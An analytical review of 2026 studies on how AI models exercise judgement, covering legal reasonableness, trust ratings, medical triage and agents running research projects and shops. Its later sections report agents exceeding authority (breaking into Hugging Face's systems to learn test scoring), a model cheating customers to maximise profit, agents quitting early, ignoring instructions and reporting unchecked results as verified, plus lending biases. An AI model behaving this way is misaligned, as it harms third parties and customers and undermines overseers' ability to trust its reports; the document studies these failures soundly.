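Much of the law depends on what is "reasonable". A shop must clean up a spill within a reasonable time, but no statute sets the number of minutes. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 people and 26 models for the right quantity in 25 such situations. About half the people gave the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal amount. Each model answered every question 20 times without giving an explanation. None of the models was newer than 2025.

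Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgements. For the reasonable delay to a building project, and for the number of inappropriate comments a colleague should make before someone reports them, they found no significant difference between people and models. On 16 of the 25 questions, though, the two groups differed significantly on all three statistical tests, which compared how scattered the answers were, their overall distribution, and which group tended to give higher numbers. Some of the typical (median) answers were a long way apart:

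| What the question asked for | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Length of a police traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Ban on a former employee working for competitors | 6 months | 12 months |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |

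Patel and colleagues say the models' typical answers were never wildly different from people's, which is hard to accept when the models' typical detention was 90 days, nine times as long as people's. They see signs that the models lean towards governments and companies, though they didn't design the questions to detect this. Another possible explanation is that American law gives the government 90 days to deport someone after a final order, and generally requires detention during that time. The models may have given an answer closer to a lawyer's, based on a statute most people don't know.

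The models also agreed with each other far more than people did. When asked how much notice a landlord should give before entering a flat, nearly all of them answered 24 hours, the legal minimum in several American states. They treated a flexible standard as a fixed rule. A landlord might reasonably give three days' notice to replace a kitchen but ten minutes' notice to fix a burst pipe.

Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly more like those of men, white people, older people and graduates than like those of other participants. On a scale where 1 means the same pattern of answers, the average similarity was 0.702 for white participants and 0.686 for everyone else.

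### Deciding whom to trust

Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, measured numerically how much language models and people trust a person described to them. In five scenarios, they asked how much to lend someone starting a business, how much to donate to a founder's charity, how many hours to leave a child with a babysitter, how many days to travel with a guide, and how far to trust a senior manager. Each scenario had 144 versions, which made the person high or low in competence, kindness and integrity and varied their sex, age and religion. Five models from OpenAI and Google, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every version 12 times, for a total of 43,200 simulations. About 1,000 people each answered one version from a smaller selection.

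Both the models and the people distinguished the good candidates from the bad ones, but the models reacted more strongly. When the description of the manager changed from low to high competence, the models' average rating of competence rose by 3.58 points and people's by 1.57. The models also rated the three qualities more independently. For the manager, the correlation between ratings of kindness and integrity was 0.72 among people and 0.34 for GPT-5 (1 would mean that they always rose and fell together). People showed more of what psychologists call the halo effect, in which a judgement of one quality influences judgements of others. This was a mistake in the experiment, because the descriptions varied the qualities independently, but it may be reasonable elsewhere if honest people also tend to be kind.

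In the loan scenario, most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to a man than to a woman. They also favoured Jewish applicants by between $2,000 and $14,000, depending on the model. These differences are faults by any standard of lending, since nothing else about the applicants differed. Lerman and Dover report that such biases were weaker and less consistent among people. But the study could detect a small bias much more easily in a model than in people, because each model answered 1,728 times, while only about 200 people answered each scenario and their answers varied widely.

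The study can show that GPT-5 separates competence from kindness more clearly than people do. But nobody in it borrowed money or looked after a child, so it can't show whether GPT-5 would choose better borrowers than people would.

### Agreement, expertise and results

Sometimes a model should agree with people. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, points out that some legal tests depend on what ordinary people think, such as whether an advertisement would mislead a reasonable consumer. He considers models most useful for these tests. In questions of consent, a court must also decide what people were *entitled* to rely on, so Arbel would use models as evidence of what people understand and leave the rest of the decision to a human judge.

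Even where agreement is the right aim, a high score can be misleading. Suppose 70% of people think a delay is reasonable and 30% don't. Two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A program that always answers "reasonable" agrees with a random person 70% of the time, so it scores higher than a person would, even though it has only learned which answer is more popular. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) makes a related comparison on a legal task. GPT-4.1 missed the average human answer by 19.7 percentage points, while the typical person missed it by 21 to 23.

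Averages are more problematic as a benchmark in sentencing. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) found that every model it tested came closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges did. It suggests that properly prompted models can therefore sentence more accurately, but this follows only if the average is about right. If judges as a group were too harsh, a model that always gave their average sentence would also be too harsh but would still score perfectly.

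Judging a model against experts avoids mistakes common among the public but keeps the experts' own. If the experts follow the guidelines, a model that stopped seven of Mary's ten recommended drugs would score worse, even if that was the better decision. Patients' outcomes could show that it was better, since they don't depend on the experts' beliefs, but they take time to observe and don't settle disputes about values.

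Researchers sometimes save money by using other models as graders, which makes the standard even harder to interpret. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to grade legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The models and the human graders rated the same set-up best out of three, but the models' detailed grades were closer to each other than to the human grades. GPT-5.5 matched the human ranking most closely, with a correlation of only 0.33. Agreement among several models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, because they may share errors.

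### Cases that people have already sorted

Someone has to use judgement to write up a case before a model can assess it. Whoever writes up a medical case decides which symptoms to mention and leaves out most of what a doctor would see and hear. In the war crimes appeal, a lower court had supposedly already established the facts. Lerman and Dover's descriptions indicate whether the babysitter is honest, which a parent would have to work out from a conversation and perhaps a call to a previous employer. These tests therefore spare both people and machines much of the work of noticing what matters. This makes the comparison unfair to people only if they are better than machines at that work.

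In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain a description of a medical problem and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and they sometimes misread or ignored the models' advice.

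These models were old when the study appeared, and the participants were acting out illnesses they didn't have. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a system that scores well on written cases will do well with the public. A doctor who got incomplete answers would ask more questions, so the study also tests whether a model can work out what to ask.

A system built to ask questions seems to do better. *A Prospective Clinical Feasibility Study of a Conversational Diagnostic AI in an Ambulatory Primary Care Clinic* (2026) tested Google's AMIE on 100 patients at an American clinic. Before seeing a doctor, each patient described the problem to AMIE in a text chat, with a human supervisor ready to step in. Reviewers who didn't know which plans came from AMIE rated its plans for what to do next about as appropriate and safe as the doctors'. They thought the doctors' plans were more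 practical and better value for money.

This is fairly strong evidence that a machine can gather much of what it needs from a real patient. The doctors' advantage may come from facts the chat doesn't include, such as how steadily a patient walks or which tests the hospital can do this week. A machine could get some of these facts from other sources, so the gap isn't evidence of a ceiling.

### Rare and serious mistakes

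The supervisors in the AMIE study never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but a hundred patients are too few to show that dangerous mistakes are rare. If each conversation independently has a probability p of a dangerous mistake, the chance of seeing none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. For 100 conversations, this is 5% when p is about 3%, so the study is compatible with dangerous mistakes in up to about 3% of conversations. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, researchers would need about 3,000 conversations without such a mistake.

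An average score counts all errors equally, however serious they are. Suppose two systems each make the right decision for 95 patients in 100. The first orders an unnecessary blood test for each of the remaining five, while the second sends home five people who are having heart attacks. They get the same score, but the second system's judgement is worse. *First, Do NOHARM* found that models' safety was only moderately related to their scores on existing tests of medical knowledge and general ability, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.64. Squaring these correlations suggests that the test scores account for only about 40% of the variation in safety.

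Serious errors can also cluster in a particular kind of case. In *ChatGPT Health Performance in a Structured Test of Triage Recommendations*, Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) used 60 cases written by doctors, each in 16 versions, to test a service that OpenAI had launched in January. The service recognised textbook emergencies such as strokes, so a test using only strokes would have made it look very safe. But overall it underestimated the urgency of 52% of emergencies, and in some cases involving a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within a day or two.

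Ordinary statistical practice can hide such errors too. Patel and colleagues removed extreme answers from both people and models, which makes sense when the aim is to compare typical answers. They asked the models 520 times how many hours a 12-year-old can reasonably stay home alone and kept 414 answers, though some of the missing ones were unusable rather than extreme. Even after removing extreme answers, they found that models that otherwise hardly varied gave a few answers far from the rest on several questions. A sensible median would not help a parent who got one of those answers.

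People also make rare, serious mistakes, and comparisons seldom include enough cases to measure these either. A doctor's occasional lapse affects one patient, while a flaw in a widely used model can recur wherever the same kind of case comes up. This makes the model's flaw more dangerous, but also easier to find and correct once someone has collected the cases.

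## How AI systems judge when they run a project themselves

A test with written cases ends once the model has answered. Someone running a project also has to choose a goal, divide a budget, notice when a plan has failed and decide when to stop, often without being told that any of these decisions is needed. Several groups tested AI agents on such work in 2026. Most used scientific research, particularly AI research, because many forecasts of very fast AI progress assume that agents will soon be able to do it.

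### Six days to write a paper

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Neither paper was public yet, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. The original authors had spent months on the same questions and could mark the agents' work. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation. The papers covered how far people can control the personas that language models adopt, and how to detect when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

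Each question went to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, which had six days, $3,000 of model credit and additional credit for renting processors. It was told to write a paper good enough for a top conference. It could delegate work to copies of itself, check its remaining time and money, and send drafts to AI reviewers.

The agents did nearly all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, although 9 of 11 collaborators had predicted the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those the original authors had started with. But the authors scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, a reject and a strong reject.

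Kirgis and colleagues found five kinds of failure in the agents' logs. One was a poor sense of what a good paper needs. The agent that had to build a detector tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no working signal exists, which one reviewer called "a huge leap". Another was a lack of creativity in responding to criticism. When AI reviewers objected to the design of a study, the agents added caveats and made smaller claims instead of designing a better study. A third was that the agents were bad at starting again. The detector agent gave up on six approaches in its first 14 hours and didn't look for another, though it had more than 100 hours left.

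The other failures were in using resources and following instructions. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Over the days, both agents also stopped following instructions they had acknowledged at the start. Both papers ran onto a tenth page, and NeurIPS would have rejected them without review for exceeding the nine-page limit.

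The AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts thought most damning, but they listed these among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all about the same weight. The agents had the fatal flaw on their list and didn't recognize it as fatal, whereas Dennett's third robot never finished sorting the relevant facts from the rest.

To check whether the software around Opus 4.8 was to blame, Kirgis and colleagues ran the detector question again with GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex, OpenAI's own agent software. Opus 4.8 had mostly used artificial data. The new agent found real data, but its experiments were still too small and its paper contributed nothing new. It also made the opposite mistake with money, spending all $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, with nearly 100 hours left.

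Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were marking a machine's work. They had also answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harder to please. Kapoor and Narayanan, who see AI as a normal technology, worked on the study, which discloses that some of its core team doubt that AI will soon improve itself uncontrollably.

A bigger problem for comparing the agents with people is that no researcher had to answer the same questions in six days. The original research took far longer, and a good researcher might well fail to write an acceptable paper in under a week, but she would be less likely to stop seven hours early with half her money left. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't reply that they had found nothing worth publishing. They were at least honest enough to drop a claim that would have impressed reviewers when results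 went against it.

### Choosing experiments

The shadow evaluations tested many skills at once. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, isolated one of them, choosing experiments for a problem that somebody else has set. The model they are testing describes an experiment in words, a separate agent writes the code, runs it and reports back, and the model decides what to try next. There are eight tasks, such as selecting the data for training a language model, and each has a score. Jaffe and Sherburn also hired 24 human experts to do the tasks under the same conditions, at least two for each, and used the best attempt as the standard. They then calculated

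multiplier = computing time the expert needed to reach score s / computing time the model needed to reach s,

where s is the final score of whichever did worse. If a model takes 20 hours to reach a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 got a multiplier of 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37) at an average cost of $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Opus 4.8, whose two very poor papers the NeurIPS authors had rejected, got 0.84, with an interval that includes 1. So it came close to the best experts once somebody else had chosen the problem and the measure of success. The tasks differ in other ways too, but Jaffe and Sherburn tested the effect of the score directly by withholding it on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant.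 The experts always had the score, so people might lose just as much without it.

The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest of them first measured how much the score varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The experts showed no advantage in originality, however. Another model checked 540 of the models' final submissions against the literature and found no truly new component in them or in the experts' submissions.

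*RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) also let the models choose the question. It gave six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, seven recent papers on language processing. Each model worked on each paper twice, once alone and once as a team of copies. Each time, it proposed five small experiments, set a threshold for each result to pass, estimated the chance of passing, and ranked the five by how worthwhile they were to pursue. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including the lowest-ranked. Three models judged the results, and two of them also checked whether each experiment repeated earlier work.

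The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The agents were less good at ranking them. An agent's top-ranked experiment was the judges' favourite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing the experiment the agent wrote down first would have done about as well. The difference was 3 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to 15. Agents tended to write down the most obvious follow-up first, and they ranked it top in 47% of cases. Their top-ranked experiments also passed the agents' own thresholds more often than their bottom-ranked ones, 47% of the time compared with 29%. So the agents seem to have favoured obvious, safe experiments.

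We learn little from an experiment that is sure to pass, so a high pass rate isn't a sign of good judgement. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol set themselves stricter tests than the two large Claude models, and their sound experiments passed about half as often as the Claude models' did. They also proposed two-thirds of the experiments that the reviewers thought extended the original paper in a way few researchers would have listed. But the reviewers recommended a larger follow-up study more often for the Claude models' experiments.

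Models made all these judgements, and two of the three judges were also among the six models being tested. The judges also ranked obvious follow-ups higher. No human researchers ranked the same experiments. The agents knew that all five experiments would go ahead, so a bad ranking had no consequences for them. Kanke suggests giving agents a fixed budget to divide among their own proposals, and giving people the same budget for comparison.

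### Evidence against the plan

The agents in the shadow evaluations gave up their best ideas too easily, after small and weak tests. Agents in other studies held on to beliefs despite evidence against them. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a simple example. A YouTuber asked ChatGPT what would happen if he held a pen level with both hands and let go of one end. ChatGPT predicted that the end would drop. He then showed it live video of himself holding the pen level with one hand, and it replied that it had seen the pen rotate "exactly as expected".

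*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) examined how AI agents reason in laboratory work. The agents did tasks such as identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution, and a model labelled each step of their records with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence or change of belief. In 68% of the labelled records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53%, it made a claim that it never tested. Only 26% showed the agent changing its mind because a result had refuted its hypothesis.

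The 26% figure isn't the share of refutations that agents heeded, because an agent whose first hypothesis was right had nothing to revise. The models were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, all from 2025 or earlier. People are prone to this fault too. In a 1960 experiment, the psychologist Peter Wason asked people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, and most tried only examples that fitted their first guess.

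More recent work suggests that the problem persists. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examines runs in which an agent had gone wrong. In 68 of them, the record contained evidence that the agent was wrong before the mistake's effects showed. Agents acted on the evidence in seven of these runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. One agent assigned to check results noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms in question as verified. Since these were all faulty runs, they can't show how often agents catch a mistake in time.

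When evidence conflicts with what a model already knows, it isn't obvious that the model should follow the evidence. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) secretly edited the data behind 18 biology questions so that the evidence for the right answer disappeared or pointed to another answer. Claude agents were right 95% of the time with the original data, but they were still right 83% of the time with no data. They got the original question right and responded properly to both kinds of edit in only 41% of cases. In one run, the researchers had deleted from the data the gene that marks a certain type of cell. The agent noticed that the gene was missing but named it anyway, as "the only option left".

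A biologist who knew which gene marks those cells might also keep believing it, just as Brian Cantwell Smith wouldn't believe that his coffee cup had jumped. But she would say that this data couldn't show that the gene marks them. When Zhang and Li hid the names of the genes, so that the agents had little prior knowledge to rely on, the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could evidently read the data, but they had difficulty deciding how much it should count against what they had learned before.

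Ríos-García and colleagues doubt that better software around a model can fix this. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability explained far more of the differences in success than the software did. But they compared only two general-purpose set-ups, neither built to make an agent revise its beliefs. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a set-up built to do that. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its beliefs. An agent that had to record its hypotheses, the evidence on each and its changing confidence went through the whole cycle, including the updating. This shows that these models can carry out the missing step, though recording changes in belief doesn't guarantee better conclusions.

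### Running a shop

Success is easier to measure in a business than in a research paper, because one can count the money. In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the company Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending machine for months. It starts with $500, orders stock, sets prices and pays a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with about $2,200 on average, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. But every model failed in some runs. In one, Sonnet decided to close the business, saw that it was still being charged the daily fee, and tried to report this to the FBI as a crime.

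Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real shop in the company's San Francisco office that Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran at a loss for about a month. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave Anthropic's employees a discount, although nearly all its customers were employees. When one of them pointed this out, the agent agreed and said it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. Later that year, newer models with better tools mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk them into bad deals.

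Higher profits don't always mean better judgement. In *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 earned a record average of about $8,000 in a later version of the simulation. The model had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, and it promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. A sensible employee given the same instructions would understand that they didn't cover cheating customers.

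### Exceeding their authority

Agents also overstepped outside simulations in 2026. In July a large group of OpenAI's agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and thought their main motive was to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests that people had set up incorrectly. In September OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably kept within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

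An agent that does this may have misjudged what it was allowed to do, or it may have known it wasn't allowed and gone ahead because it was pursuing something else. If it has poor judgement about permission, it should sometimes go too far and sometimes stop to ask about things that anyone would have let it do. If it has different aims, it should mostly go wrong in ways that serve those aims, and perhaps more often when it expects nobody to notice.

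By this test, the Hugging Face break-in looks more like a matter of aims than of judgement, since learning how an evaluation is scored helps an agent to score well. Aiming for a high score needn't be strange or hostile, because much of agents' training rewards it. Anthropic's cases are harder to interpret, because a badly set-up evaluation can mislead an agent about what it is allowed to do. The agents in the shadow evaluations left unused some of the time and money they had permission to spend, which does look like poor judgement.

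The two explanations can also overlap. Practical judgement includes working out what stated goals leave open, and an agent that takes "maximise your balance" to permit cheating has done this badly, even if its aims are exactly the ones it was given. Aristotle would call it clever but lacking in practical wisdom. The difference matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because better judgement would correct a misunderstanding but would make an agent with bad aims better at achieving them.

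Laboratories still keep the largest decisions for people. Kanke reports that METR examined how four leading companies used agents internally in early 2026 and saw no sign that any of them let agents decide what to research or how to spend money. OpenAI said in September that its automated "research intern" worked under human direction and that people still set its research priorities. This might be because agents are bad at such decisions, but a company might also withhold them from a capable agent that it couldn't trust.

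### Whether the failures are built in

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap that abduction requires. Abduction means inventing a cause or a new principle to explain something surprising. He thinks the models have mastered induction, which finds a general pattern in many cases, and are quickly mastering deduction, which works out what follows from given premises.

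Zahavy's example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. When Einstein began work on it in 1907, Newton's theory of gravity fitted every known observation except a tiny shift in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had blamed on an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost no error to reduce, so induction couldn't have led it to a new theory. Deduction couldn't either, because it starts from premises, and the new principles were themselves premises. Zahavy argues that Einstein found them by imagining physical situations and what they would feel like, which led him to the idea that acceleration mimics gravity. A model that has learned only from text can't do this, he says, but a system that could also simulate the physical world might. He is therefore claiming a ceiling for language models, not for machines in general.

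A conflict with another theory, like a prediction error, can be a sign that a theory needs replacing. Zahavy accepts that an AI could notice the conflict between Newton's mechanics and the theory of electromagnetism, which was part of what drove Einstein. He replies that spotting a conflict is easier than finding the right principles to resolve it. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) also questions the role of the body, arguing that some leaps need no physical experience, such as recognising that two separately developed theories have the same structure. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) denies that the leap is a single ability, since mathematicians reach new ideas in several ways.

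In *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*, Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato (2026) tested a small part of Einstein's leap, giving up the answer that comes naturally. They gave models incomplete tables that have a standard mathematical completion, then added conditions that ruled out that completion and left only one other answer. Three models that normally gave the standard answer found the unusual one in 159 of 162 trials. Across 14 models, the standard answer appeared only once in 13,300 attempts. But Shi and colleagues told the models which conditions to meet and what form the answer should take, whereas Einstein had to work out for himself which assumption to drop.

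How much Zahavy's argument matters for practical judgement depends on the definition of abduction. Under a broad definition, it means explaining a surprising fact by its likely cause, which doctors do in every diagnosis and language models do well. If it covers only finding new fundamental principles, hardly any people manage it either, and a machine could match a competent doctor or manager without it. The argument also doesn't explain what went wrong in the shadow evaluations. The agents' first hypotheses were good enough to interest the experts, but the agents failed later, in testing the hypotheses and deciding what to do when the tests went badly.

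Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) make a broader structural argument about the natural sciences in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. Two of them, Krishnan and Jablonka, also worked on the study of agents that ignored evidence. The group argues that projects involving AI drift towards problems that are easy to measure. Published papers leave out the practical know-how of laboratory work and most failed experiments, so a model trained on them is not shown how scientists decide to abandon an idea. Training on human preferences then pushes models towards what most people already think. Most tests also reward a single correct prediction, while an investigation lasts months and must be checked against physical experiments.

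To support the point about consensus, Bisht and colleagues asked 12 models for new hypotheses based on published papers. For papers on materials, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6. But people who read the same paper may also have similar ideas. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the hypotheses of reasoning models were as varied as those of human authors. It also found a different weakness, which was that every model was far less likely than people to propose that an expected effect would be absent.

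Some of the structural problems apply to people as well. Bisht and colleagues mention Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern in a crystal that the accepted theory said was impossible. They think a statistical model would probably have discarded it. Shechtman kept it, but his colleagues, who had learned from much the same literature, were hostile for years. Other problems have known remedies. In 2016 Raccuglia and colleagues trained a program on unpublished failed experiments, and it beat experienced chemists at predicting which conditions would produce new crystals. Bisht and colleagues say that AI scientists aren't impossible, but they claim that bigger models and better software won't be enough without changes in training.

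People who think the failures are temporary can point to how quickly models have improved. On TasteVal, the multiplier rose from 0.07 for o1, a 2024 model, to 2.3 for Opus 5.5. It has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But this is a rise in efficiency, and the quality of the models' final results has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. Jaffe and Sherburn, who don't measure how well models choose problems, also warn that this skill may be improving more slowly.

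There is much less evidence about that part of the work. The models in Kanke's study are newer than Opus 4.8 and still couldn't clearly pick out their best ideas, but he tested no older models, so his results don't show whether models have improved at this. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the shadow evaluations with stronger models and more papers. One of their two original papers is now public, so they will need new questions. To measure any progress, they would have to give Opus 4.8 the new questions as well.
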